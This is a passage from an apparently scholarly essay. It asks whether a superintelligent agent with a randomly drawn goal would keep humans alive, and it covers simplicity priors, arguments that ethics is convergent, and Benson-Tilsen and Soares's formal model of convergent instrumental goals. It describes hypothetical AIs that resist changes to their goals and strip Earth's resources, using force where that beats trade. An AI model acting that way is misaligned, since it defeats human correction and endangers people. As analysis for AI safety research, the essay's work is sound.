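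In a 2022 forum discussion, one commenter cited the value of information to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. The commenter argued that boredom isn't an arbitrary human trait, because exploring unfamiliar things gives any agent information it may need later. The commenter also argued that any agent has reason to want its thoughts to be about real things, since an accurate picture of the world helps with every goal. The commenter predicted that one could write more interesting books about the life of a paperclip maximizer than all the books written so far, though its universe would still be much worse by human standards than one run by a friendly AI.

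If this is right, a machine with a random goal would still have some of what humans value, but the humans might be gone. The online post *Why no interesting unaligned singularity* quotes someone asking Yudkowsky whether the AI might at least produce something amusing or cool if everyone is dead. Yudkowsky said no, and elsewhere he doubted that anyone would be there to appreciate it. Either way, the commenter's argument is about how interesting the future would be, and it gives the machine no reason to keep people in it.

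### Would an agent that loved truth or complexity keep people?

Other writers make curiosity, or something like it, the agent's final goal. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page in their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares report that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed an AI that wanted to make things as simple as possible would love humans, because humans are such good simplifiers. They also describe the plan of xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, in the hope that it would keep humans because they generate truths and inspire curiosity.

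These proposals are about particular goals that someone would choose for a machine. Even if they are correct, they are relevant to Sia only if a random goal is likely to resemble curiosity. Neither proposal includes that claim, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the proposals would work anyway. In their example, the AI's goal is symmetry instead of truth, because it is easier to think clearly about a goal that doesn't sound noble. An AI that loved symmetry could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, even though humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things like car wheels. If for some reason it had to use humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one, and it would have no reason to let the clones walk around freely if storing them took fewer resources. Farmers who wanted eggs have treated hens in much the same way, and people who want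 better conditions for hens want them because they care about hens.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans won't come close to being the best way to satisfy any concrete measure of truth-seeking. This is too strong, because an agent that wanted above all to know what undisturbed people would do next would have to leave some people undisturbed. But its goal would be about people, and *If Anyone Builds It* allows that an agent with preferences about us could treat us well. Facts about arithmetic would satisfy a general love of truth just as well as facts about people.

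Whether an agent that loved complexity would value human welfare depends on how it measured complexity. If it used the length of the shortest description, random noise would score highest, because no description of the noise is much shorter than the noise itself, and the agent would prefer a cloud of hot gas to a city.

A more promising measure is logical depth, which is roughly how long it takes to compute something from its shortest description. *Proposal*, an online post that recommends a goal of this kind for a superintelligence, explains that a string of ones is shallow because a tiny program can print it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and simply prints it. A string of answers to a long list of logic problems is deeper, because its shortest program has to solve the problems.

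Human civilization is plausibly deep, since it took billions of years to develop from fairly simple physical laws. But a vast computer solving logic problems could be deeper still, and Sia could make one out of the matter people use. The author of the post tried to prevent this by mentioning humanity in the goal:

D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u is the universe, h is humanity, D(u) is the depth of the universe, and D(u/h) is its depth given a description of humanity. Replacing people with a fast problem-solver would raise D(u), the denominator, so the author expected this to count against the replacement. The author thought that maximizing the ratio would probably involve either humans or a great many simulations of humans. If people survive under this goal, it is because someone included humanity in the formula, and a randomly drawn goal would be unlikely to include it.

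*The Superwisdom Thesis* has a looser test, which counts something as objectively valuable if it creates, sustains or improves complex systems whose parts work together. It argues that turning the biosphere into computers would fail this test by replacing evolved complexity with uniform simplicity. But an agent that applied the test could still replace people with something more intricate. The test seems mistaken because, as a commenter on Dmytry's forum post *Complexity based moral values* pointed out, although humans do value complex things, the complexity is a result of what they value and not something to strive for in itself.

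### Would intelligent agents converge on ethics?

Hall and Mark Waser thought that greater intelligence moves an agent's goals towards human welfare. If they are right, the distribution of starting goals matters much less, because agents that start with many different goals would end up valuing human welfare.

Hall, who had been writing about machine ethics since at least 2000, predicted in a 2006 lecture that within 50 years AIs would be essentially the only really moral creatures. He gave his reasons in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He thought that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this. He pointed out that crime is negatively correlated with IQ. He also pointed out that natural resources make up 26% of wealth in poor countries but 2% in rich ones, where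 most wealth comes from people's skills and from institutions such as the rule of law, which theft undermines. An AI with no fixed lifespan would also have longer to benefit from honesty and to fear discovery.

Hall also appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets while Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him 12 widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Hall concluded that much more productive AIs would still benefit from trading with us.

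The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but it doesn't compare trading with taking his workshop. Joe saves you half an hour a day, whereas a copy of you working in his place would add eight hours of your work. You can't copy yourself, and the law protects Joe, but Sia could do the equivalent and wouldn't have to fear the police. Hall came close to this point himself when he wrote that any goal structure implies self-interest, because each agent furthers its own goal more by using a resource itself than by letting another agent use it for something else.

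Hall was mostly describing a community of AIs that develop together over a decade or more, and he doubted that one would suddenly become far more powerful than the rest. He conceded that large differences in ability could remove the pressure to return favours. The difference in ability between Sia and everyone else is about as large as possible, so his argument gives little reason to think people would be safe from Sia, though it may be a good argument about the machines he had in mind.

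Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, proposed a foundation for ethics that is an "attractor" in the space of intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state or set of states that a dynamical system tends towards from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If ethics were an attractor for intelligent agents, an agent that started with a random goal could come to care about people even if the goal didn't mention them.

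But an attractor draws in only the systems that start in the right region. For the argument to apply to Sia, nearly all possible goals would have to lie in the region that leads to ethics. There is reason to think that many don't, because an agent like Omohundro's chess robot would resist any change to its goal, including one that made it care about people. Waser himself wrote that people would have to teach intelligent machines how to be nice to us and why they should be.

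*The Superwisdom Thesis* makes the strongest claim of this kind. It says that a mind capable of improving itself must recognize objective value and cannot keep a goal that conflicts with it. Its evidence is that very different systems arrive at the same efficient patterns, such as hexagonal cells, which cover a surface with the least total edge. This is good evidence that intelligent agents will agree about geometry, but a paperclip maximizer could also recognize that hexagons are efficient and use them to store paperclips. The argument also requires that recognizing value makes an agent pursue it. The orthogonality thesis denies this, and examples about efficiency don't support it.

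### Goertzel and open-ended intelligence

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, is a well-known critic of the small-target argument, but he did not claim that random goals would include people. In 2010 he wrote an essay about what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. In 2015 he restated the idea as three claims: many possible minds are much more powerful than humans and indifferent to them; the powerful minds we build will possibly, or very probably, be among these; and advanced minds indifferent to us will probably do things that are bad for us.

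He agreed that human-friendly minds seem to be a small fraction of those that could physically exist. He was unsure whether indifferent minds would do harm, since very advanced ones might go somewhere we can't even detect. His main objection was to the claim that the minds we build will very probably be indifferent. When members of the Institute said that a random mind would almost surely not care about humans, he answered "Quite possibly not", but added that a mind that humans engineer and teach is not random, and neither are its descendants.

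In a 2002 essay, Goertzel had asked which moral systems would be likely to survive over time among such machines. This is different from asking which are possible or most numerous. In 2015 he applied the same approach to Omohundro's drives. He thought the winners of a struggle between superintelligences might be those that didn't insist on preserving their own goals, because they would be free to build any more powerful successor. If so, survival would change the distribution of goals. But Goertzel gave no argument that the struggle would favour kind goals, and a contest that rewards only power could just as easily eliminate concern for people.

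Goertzel also discussed a paper by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas on what they call open-ended intelligence. As he describes their view, an intelligent system organizes and transforms itself in close contact with an environment that is also organizing itself, in ways the system can only partly know. It does not maximize a fixed reward. This view treats the agent, as well as the world, as a complex dynamical system. Such an agent might have no stable utility function, in which case we couldn't ask whether a random draw would give it one that included human welfare.

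Goertzel thought this view made the dangers look smaller and the future more open and uncertain. But developing in close contact with a complex environment doesn't make a system protect what is there. Cities, for example, develop in close contact with the surrounding countryside and have built over much of it.

Goertzel's most useful objection was that Bostrom's thesis is vague in claiming that a "wide range" of goals would lead agents to seek the same means. He asked whether this meant 10% of goals, 90%, 1% or 0.01%, and said nobody knew enough to give even a rough figure. The same question applies to anyone who says a random goal would probably include humanity. The answer could be 1% or 63% depending on how many features the goal covers, and we can't infer the number of features from the complexity of the world.

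## What "random" means and how the answer depends on it, from 2015

Nobody can say what share of goals would include humanity without first saying how likely each goal is. Arbital's entry on random utility functions is one of the few attempts to specify those likelihoods. Yudkowsky probably wrote it. Arbital's index credits him with most of the entries on closely related terms, and according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, he, Soares, the researcher Paul Christiano and others wrote a lot of material for the site from about 2015 to 2017. The project ended in 2017, according to the February 2025 announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The entry is now on the Alignment Forum.

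### Drawing a goal as a program

Arbital defines a random utility function as one drawn from a simple probability measure over formal, compact specifications of utility functions. For example, we can write each utility function as a computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number, and draw a program at random, with shorter programs more likely. This is a simplicity prior, and stating it exactly requires a measure of simplicity.

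The usual measure is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A row of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains that most of that program's length goes into recording the number 1,000,000, and even that can be shortened to 10^6. The text of *Romeo and Juliet* has much higher complexity. It compresses somewhat because Shakespeare repeats words, but no very short program is likely to print the exact play.

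Something can look complicated and still have low complexity. The Mandelbrot set is a shape that shows new detail however closely we zoom in, but a very simple rule generates all of it. A small piece of the shape can have higher complexity than the whole, because a program that draws only that piece needs both the rule and the piece's exact location.

The simplicity prior gives each utility function U a probability proportional to

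2^(−K(U))

If you write a program by tossing a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0, the chance of producing one particular 10-bit program is 1/2^10, or one in 1,024. Every extra bit halves that chance. A utility function whose program is 20 bits longer than another's is therefore about a million times less likely.

Arbital suggests several amendments. One deals with programs that never stop running and so never assign an outcome a utility. Another would keep extremely simple programs from getting almost all of the probability. One of the simplest returns zero for every outcome, and an agent with that goal would have no reason to do anything. A third would require goals that an agent could pursue with a feasible amount of computation and by physically possible means. Arbital doesn't say how much probability should move from short programs to long ones, although this affects how often a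 goal would mention people.

### Complexity of value as a claim about optima

Arbital's version of the complexity of value thesis is that the attainable outcome that scores highest on a random utility function is very probably no better than paperclips. The claim is about what an agent would bring about, so it could be true even if people appeared somewhere in the agent's goal.

In *Complexity of value*, another Arbital entry, last updated in April 2016, Yudkowsky says that an AI that had to do the right thing "without further looking at humans" would need a large amount of information in its utility function. He cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and thinks that we can't reduce these to one another. A weak agent that cares only about happiness might give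 people a little more freedom because freedom makes them happier, but a powerful one would make a large number of brains as happy as possible and would have no use for freedom.

These two versions of the thesis aren't equivalent. Even if human values take many bits to write down, a much shorter goal might happen to have a good optimum. For example, a landowner who only wants to get rid of mosquitoes might end up with a thriving frog pond. To get from the claim about length to the claim about optima, Yudkowsky needs the further premise, which he calls incompressibility, that no simple instruction will happen to be aimed at high-value outcomes.

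Yudkowsky's main reason is that most long strings of data can't be compressed. There are 2^8,000 strings of 1,000 bytes, since a byte is eight bits, but far fewer programs of 990 bytes or less, so such programs can produce only a tiny share of the strings. He gives the share as less than one in 1,024, which is about right for a saving of ten bits. For a saving of ten bytes it is roughly one in 10^24, so his argument is stronger than he makes it sound.

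However, the calculation is about strings picked at random, and human values didn't arise that way. They came from evolution, which may have started from quite simple physical laws. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there is no general proof that every short instruction must fail. He also considers a possible exception, a simple machine with perhaps 100 internal states that re-runs evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one like us. The rules for a machine of that size take about 1,700 bits to write down, so under the simplicity prior it would be far more likely than a goal that took 8,000 bits. It would still be extremely unlikely, and Arbital's third amendment would exclude it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power.

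Like the fragility of value, the thesis could be true even if people survived. Yudkowsky gives 90% or even 20% of the value the future could have had as examples of an adequate result. If Sia left the Earth alone and turned every other reachable planet into paperclips, the result would fall far short of either figure, but eight billion people might be doing well.

### A distribution that favours no outcome

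Another natural meaning of "random" gives every distinguishable outcome its own random utility between 0 and 1. Arbital excludes this meaning because no agent could pursue such a goal. If 300 yes-or-no features describe an outcome, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible outcomes, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. No pattern connects their utilities, so an agent would have to check them all to find the best one.

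This is still worth working through as an example of a symmetric distribution, which stays the same when we relabel the outcomes. Symmetric distributions give a simple answer to the question of preservation. Suppose Sia can bring about N outcomes, and there is never a tie for the best. Let p_i be the probability that outcome i is the best.

1. Swap the labels of any two outcomes, i and j. The distribution stays the same, so p_i = p_j.
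2. This holds for every pair, so all N probabilities are equal.
3. Exactly one outcome is the best, so the probabilities add up to 1, and each of them is 1/N.

If humans do well in M of the N outcomes, then

P(preservation) = M/N

With three outcomes, for example, there are six possible rankings, all equally likely, and each outcome comes first in two of them. If Sia can bring about a million outcomes and humans do well in 200 of them, the chance of preservation is 0.02%. The result is the same whether we draw the utilities from a bell curve or evenly between 0 and 1, and whether or not they are independent, as long as the distribution is symmetric.

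Arbital's feasibility objection doesn't apply to every symmetric distribution. We could pick one outcome at random and give it a utility of 1 and all the others 0. In the example with 300 features, writing down that goal takes only 300 bits, and an agent could aim for the chosen outcome. The chance of preservation would still be M/N.

The formula includes only outcomes that the agent can bring about. A chess program whose options are limited to 40 legal moves could have a random utility function and still be harmless, because people are fine after all 40 moves. A random utility function becomes dangerous in an agent like Sia, which can bring about many outcomes with no people in them. The derivation doesn't assume that Sia wants resources or fears interference. If Sia removes people under most randomly drawn utility functions, it does so because most of the outcomes it can bring about have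 no people in them.

For the weaker readings of "nonzero value", assigning each outcome an independent random number gives much the same answers as the bell-curve weights did. If two outcomes differ only in how well people are doing, Sia almost certainly prefers one to the other, and half the time it prefers the one in which people do better. But the numbers for different pairs are independent, so Sia would want people to do well in about half of all possible surroundings and badly in the other half. It would hardly ever have a consistent attitude to human welfare.

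### How we list the outcomes

We can't calculate M/N until we have a list of outcomes. If we sort everything Sia could do into two outcomes, "humans do well" and "humans do not", then N is 2, M is 1, and the chance of preservation is 1/2. But we could instead describe the same possibilities by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the air is breathable and whether there is enough to eat. If humans do well only when all 20 features have the right answer, then just one of the 2^20 combinations preserves them, and the chance falls to one in 1,048,576. If only five of the 20 features mattered to people, the chance would be 1/32.

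These calculations differ only in how finely they divide the possibilities. Someone hopeful about Sia can choose the short list, someone worried can choose the long one, and both can say they have favoured no outcome.

Philosophers have known about this problem for a long time. The principle of indifference tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Keynes's example of the unseen book cover shows that the principle contradicts itself if we switch between ways of dividing up the colours. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a geometrical example in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. What is the chance that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least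 three reasonable ways to answer:

- *Random endpoints.* Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and the other end anywhere on the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the other end lands between the two far corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
- *Random distance.* Choose a direction, then place the chord at a random distance from the centre. It is longer than a side if that distance is less than half the radius. The answer is 1/2.
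- *Random midpoint.* Choose any point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

"Random chord" and "random goal" have no single meaning until someone specifies how the chord or goal is drawn. Bertrand's answers for the chord differ by at most a factor of two, while the answers for Sia differ by a factor of half a million.

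A list of outcomes drawn from physics would have one entry for every possible arrangement of the atoms within Sia's reach. Nearly all of these arrangements are something like gas or sludge, so the chance of preservation would be unimaginably small, and the chance of paperclips would be almost as small. Sia would most likely want one exact arrangement of gas that no human could distinguish from any other, and neither side of the dispute has an agent like that in mind.

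Infinite lists cause a different problem, because no distribution can give every item the same probability. Programs can be any length, so infinitely many of them could specify a utility function. If each had a probability of one in a billion, two billion of them would have a total probability of 2, but the total for all programs must be 1. Any other probability above zero also makes the total too large, and a probability of zero makes the total zero.

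Any distribution over all possible programs therefore has to favour some of them. At most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more, so beyond some length every program must be less likely than that. This gives the simplicity prior some support, but it doesn't imply that the probability should halve with each extra bit. Nor does it rule out a distribution in which one particular long program, perhaps about human welfare, is quite likely.

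### What the simplicity prior favours

Under the simplicity prior, each bit needed to specify humans makes a goal that refers to them less probable. Specifying humans can take more bits than specifying the whole universe. Arbital points out that if a universe, or even a collection of universes, develops deterministically from the laws of physics, a program can generate all of it from those laws. To print only the Earth, the program would also need a huge number of bits to specify the Earth's location. Similarly, a program that prints every possible book in order is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*.

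A reader of that entry objected that the comparison worked only if "books" included meaningless strings of letters and the shortest program for the play found it by its position among all the books. The first point is fair, since a program that printed only sensible books would have to define what makes sense. The second seems mistaken, because however the shortest program for the play works, it is almost certainly longer than a program that just counts through every string of letters.

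The simplicity prior therefore tends to favour goals about everything over goals about humans. Even a short goal such as "maximise complexity" would not necessarily favour human civilization, although civilization is complex. The most obvious measure of complexity ranks random noise above cities, and another measure, logical depth, might favour a vast computer that solves logic problems.

*On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) proposes a more careful measure of the same kind. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and a simple starting pattern may take an enormous number of steps to produce something intricate and organized. The long computation might make the result seem valuable, but less so if a slightly more complicated starting pattern produces it quickly. The paper therefore counts an object as valuable only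 if every short program that produces it is slow.

Human civilization might pass this test, but so would the results of any long calculation that has no shortcut. The vast computer is therefore as much of a problem for this measure as for logical depth.

If it takes 500 bits to define a measure of complexity and 8,000 to define human welfare (the length Yudkowsky uses for illustration), then the goal of maximizing complexity is 2^7,500 times as likely as the goal of promoting human welfare. That number has more than 2,200 digits. A crude goal of keeping some humans around might need only 600 bits, but it would still be about 10^30 times less likely than maximizing complexity.

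Short goals can more easily depend on human welfare. If a goal adds up some physical quantity over the whole universe, such as heat or complexity, the total includes whatever happens in human bodies and cities, so Sia's utility would change a little when people's lives changed. Quite a lot of short goals might depend on human welfare in this rather trivial sense without being about it.

### Could a goal refer to people cheaply?

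These estimates assume that the program has to describe people from scratch. But a superintelligence presumably already has a detailed model of the world, and a model that predicts events on Earth well must represent people somehow. If Sia's goal can refer to parts of that model, it only needs to pick out the part that represents people, rather than define a human being in terms of particles.

The relevant quantity is conditional complexity, K(U | M), the length of the shortest program that specifies U given access to the model M. Suppose the model contains 1,048,576 concepts, including human welfare. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out any one of them, so referring to human welfare takes about 20 bits instead of 8,000.

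This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human values are too complicated for a random goal to include. Yudkowsky limits his complexity of value thesis to an AI that can't look at humans for further information, so the thesis wasn't meant to rule out such a goal. He writes that there is no "simple and non-meta" solution, but a goal like "do whatever the people in your model want" would be a meta solution, because the AI would learn the details by studying people.

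Mathematically, the reply amounts to changing the programming language. A program's length depends on which language we write it in, and a language could have a one-word command for human welfare. A commenter on *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* observes that, with a suitable choice of machine to run the programs, any string at all can have a complexity of a single bit. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

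K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

Here c is the length of a program, written in A, that translates from B. Mathematicians can often ignore c because it stays the same however long x is. We can't ignore it here, since a difference of c bits changes a probability by a factor of 2^c, and c could easily be in the thousands. So the simplicity prior doesn't avoid the problem of how to list the outcomes, because we have to choose a language instead of a list.

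Short references also make every other goal shorter to specify. If it takes 20 bits to refer to human welfare, it also takes 20 bits to refer to paperclips, hexagons or the sand on Boracay. A goal that covers a single concept, picked at random from the model, has about a one in a million chance of being about human welfare. If it covers 1,000 concepts, the chance that human welfare is among them is about one in a thousand. Arbital's amendment in favour of longer programs matters here because longer programs can refer to more things.

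Many other concepts, such as money, music and smiles, involve people. If a tenth of the concepts in Sia's model involve people, a one-concept goal has a 10% chance of involving them in some way, and a ten-concept goal has a 65% chance. The argument from complex systems is fairly strong under this distribution, at least as an argument that a random goal would depend on people.

It does less well for preservation, because the best way to satisfy a goal about something human may not include any humans. In examples from Arbital's index, an AI that wants smiles makes tiny molecular smiley faces, and an AI told to make people happy fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. A goal that refers to human welfare itself would be better, but it helps only if Sia's concept of welfare matches ours. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an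 AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each suggestion is better than the last but still leaves out something the person hadn't thought to mention.

A goal that told Sia to work out what people want might avoid this. However, Arbital lists finding a simple rule that infers humans' true values from observations of them as an unsolved problem. If nobody can write such a rule on purpose, we can't say how many bits it would take, or how often a random draw would produce one. Arbital also lists the more basic problem of linking a utility function to a model of the world when we don't know what that model will look like. If a random goal refers to concept number 700,000, that concept could be people in one model and gravel in another.

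The commenter who pointed out that complexity depends on the machine also doubted that a simplicity prior suits learned goals. A learned goal might contain about as much information as the data it came from, which could be massive. If so, the goal could be far too long for a simplicity prior to give it any noticeable probability. This objection doesn't affect Sia if we stipulate that its goal comes from a simplicity prior.

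### The answer under each distribution

This table gives the chance that each reading of "nonzero value" holds under the distributions described so far, including the bell-curve weights from the argument about complex systems. Gallow and another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, later used their own distributions. The last column assumes that Sia is powerful enough to reach its attainable optimum and doesn't need people's help.

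| Distribution | Dependence | Positive weight | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, with only two outcomes: humans do well or they do not | Certain | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An independent random number for each of N outcomes | Almost certain | 1/2 in any one comparison, with no consistent attitude | M/N, or 1 in 1,048,576 if 20 features must all be right |
| A bell-curve weight on every feature | Almost certain | 1/2 | 1 in 100 if the same matter has 99 other uses, all equally likely to be the best |
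| A bell-curve weight with probability q, otherwise zero | q | q/2 | Less than q/2 if Sia clears away whatever it doesn't value |
| Simplicity prior, with people described from scratch | Possibly common, through goals about the whole universe | No reason to expect it more often than negative weight | Close to zero if no short goal has people at its optimum |
| Simplicity prior, given a model in which a tenth of the concepts involve people | About 10% if the goal covers one concept, 65% if it covers ten | About half as likely as dependence | Low, and about one in a million if it takes a one-concept goal that refers to human welfare itself |

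## A model of an agent that takes what it does not value, 2015 to 2020

An indifferent superintelligence is a danger to people only if it would take the resources they live on. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally that it would, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to prove it in a mathematical model. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They said the theorems weren't difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They wanted to state precisely when an agent would trade, leave a place alone or take what was there.

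Some critics had objected that a superintelligence would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say anything about what it will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that someone playing chess against a much stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict who will win. Their theorems similarly describe what Sia's best plans have in common and leave the details open.

### Regions, resources and utility

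In the model, the universe consists of n regions, and each region i is in some state s_i. At each time step, Sia chooses an action a_i for every region, and a rule T_i gives the region's next state:

next s_i = T_i(a_i, s_i)

Sia also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources, give them back or produce new ones. Doing nothing requires no resources, so Sia always has that option. "Resources" covers machines and technology as well as matter and energy. The model can also represent space travel, by assuming that none of Sia's actions affect a distant region until it has used the resources the journey requires.

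After a finite number of steps Sia stops, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

Sia follows the plan that makes this sum as large as possible, among the plans its resources allow. The model is deterministic, so Sia doesn't need to average over outcomes.

Let h be the region where people live. Sia is indifferent to h if U_h is constant, meaning that U_h has the same value whether h contains a thriving city or bare rock.

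### Cheap lunches and the main theorem

A null action yields no resources beyond those Sia put in, but it can still change the region. Burning down a forest for no gain is a null action, while cutting it down for timber is not.

A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that always gives back at least what Sia put in and produces something new at least once. If it needs no resources to start, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build but later collect more. Because their definition requires every action to return at least what it uses, it covers the panels only if we treat building them and recovering the energy as one long action.

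A cheap lunch is compatible with Sia's plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle.

*Lemma 1.* Suppose that b is a plan with only null actions in h, and that there is a compatible cheap lunch in h. Let c be the plan that takes the lunch and otherwise copies b. Then Sia can carry out c and, if it is indifferent to h,

U(c) = U(b)

The lunch returns all the resources it uses, so Sia never has fewer resources under c than under b and can take the same actions in every other region. Those regions end up in the same states, and Sia doesn't care about the state of h.

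It follows that if b is one of Sia's best plans, so is c. This result, Theorem 1, shows only that Sia might take something from h, since Sia could just as well choose b. To show that Sia will take something, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add the premise that the resources are useful.

*Theorem 2.* Let u be the highest utility that Sia can get from the other regions without any resources from h. Suppose that a plan b for those regions would do better, so that

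U(b) > u

and that a compatible cheap lunch in h supplies the extra resources b needs when it needs them. Then, if Sia is indifferent to h, all its best plans include a non-null action in h.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let k be the constant value that Sia gives to h. If Sia takes only null actions there, its total utility is at most u + k.
2. If it takes the lunch and follows b, its total utility is U(b) + k.
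3. U(b) + k is larger than u + k, so no plan with only null actions in h can be one of the best.

For example, if Sia can make 100 paperclips without the human region and 101 with it, Sia will use the human region.

The theorem holds for every utility function that meets its conditions, so it needs no distribution over utility functions. For the same reason, it can't be used to work out what share of random utility functions are indifferent to people. It is a version of the atoms argument and still assumes indifference.

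Its conclusion is also weaker than "people do not survive". Installing one solar panel in the Sahara would be a non-null action, and so would buying timber from people at a fair price. To conclude that Sia strips the whole region, we need to assume that additional resources remain useful to it.

### An agent that cares a little

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that isn't entirely indifferent. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that Sia gives to any state of h. If

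U(b) > u + Δ

then all of Sia's best plans still include a non-null action in h. Even if taking the lunch leaves h in the state Sia likes least, the gain elsewhere is large enough to make up for it. If u is 100, U(b) is 105 and Δ is 3, Sia takes the lunch because 105 is more than 103.

This is close to the earlier condition for clearing people away, g > c + v. The gain g is U(b) − u, and the cost c is zero because a cheap lunch returns what it borrows. But we can't tell from Δ whether Sia likes or dislikes people. If Δ is 8 in the example above, the theorem no longer applies, but people aren't necessarily safe. Sia might care a great deal about the region because it wants the people there gone.

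### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which each region is a row of m bits. Each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. Sia can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region.

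Suppose first that the human region has a weight of zero, and that the other regions have positive weights and start with at least m zeros between them. Sia then burns every bit in the human region, or all but one, because any plan that leaves two bits there unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, Sia could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, Sia must have burned some bit outside the human region, since there were at least m zeros to deal with and the human region supplied at most m − 2 units of energy. Sia would have done better to save that bit by burning one of the two spare bits instead and, if necessary, burning the other to turn the saved bit into a 1.

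Even if Sia gives the human region a positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there, because if two remained, Sia could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

In a small example, the human region starts as 1010, the pattern people need to live, and one other region starts as 0000.

| Weight on each 1 | Human region at the end | Other region at the end | Sia's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
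| 1 in the human region, 3 elsewhere | XXXX | 1111 | 12 |
| 3 in the human region, 1 elsewhere | 1111 | 1XXX | 13 |

In the first row, Sia values the human region but gains more utility by using its bits elsewhere. If it had kept the two 1s already there, its utility would have reached only 11. In the second row, Sia values the human region more than anywhere else, so it brings in energy and fills the region with 1s. In both cases, Sia destroys the pattern that people need.

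Sia would leave a pattern in place only if it has at most one 0, which is true of just 21 of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit patterns. If every pattern is equally likely to be the one people need, the chance that Sia would leave it in place is at most about one in 50,000.

Which bit Sia burns depends on whether it is a 0 or a 1, as well as on the weight of its region. Suppose there is a 1 in a region with weight 1, a 0 in a region with weight 2, and a 0 in a region with weight 3. Sia wants to turn the 0 in the region with weight 3 into a 1, and has to burn another bit to do it. It burns the 0 in the region with weight 2, because that bit contributes nothing as it is, and leaves the 1 alone even though it is in the region Sia values least. People could survive in the same way for as long as Sia had something more useless to burn.

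However, Sia's weight on the human region is a weight on 1s, not on human welfare. If each 1 stood for a person doing well, the Sia of the second row would fill the region with such people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule this out by assuming that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, which is the small-target argument again. The first row doesn't depend on that assumption, because there Sia would burn people even if it valued their welfare, since it valued something else more.

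### Trade and abundance

In the model, trade is one way for Sia to get resources from the human region, and Sia compares it with the others. Suppose trade would bring in 10 units, and force would bring in 50 but use up 5. Sia uses force, because it gains 45 units instead of 10. If people could make force use up 45 units, Sia would gain only 5 from it and would trade instead. Hall's example of trading widgets with Joe left out this comparison. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that Waser's faith in cooperation is reasonable only while a machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories, and people couldn't stop it.

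The physicist Frank Tipler was optimistic for a different reason. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), he argued that AIs would leave the Earth "and never look back", because they would have the entire universe, while humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet. He compared this to most humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, which he said is now a terrible desert. He also expected AIs to be non-violent, since he thought science depends on the peaceful exchange of ideas.

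Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that an agent could take both the asteroid belt and the Earth, so it isn't enough for Tipler to show that there is more energy elsewhere. He would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They doubted that anyone could show this, because humans have easily gained a surplus from the same planet. A square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10^8 joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. The Rift Valley seems to support them, since millions of people live there and Kenya drills it for geothermal power. Even a peaceful agent might strip the Earth, since doing so requires no more malice than a paperclip maximizer has.

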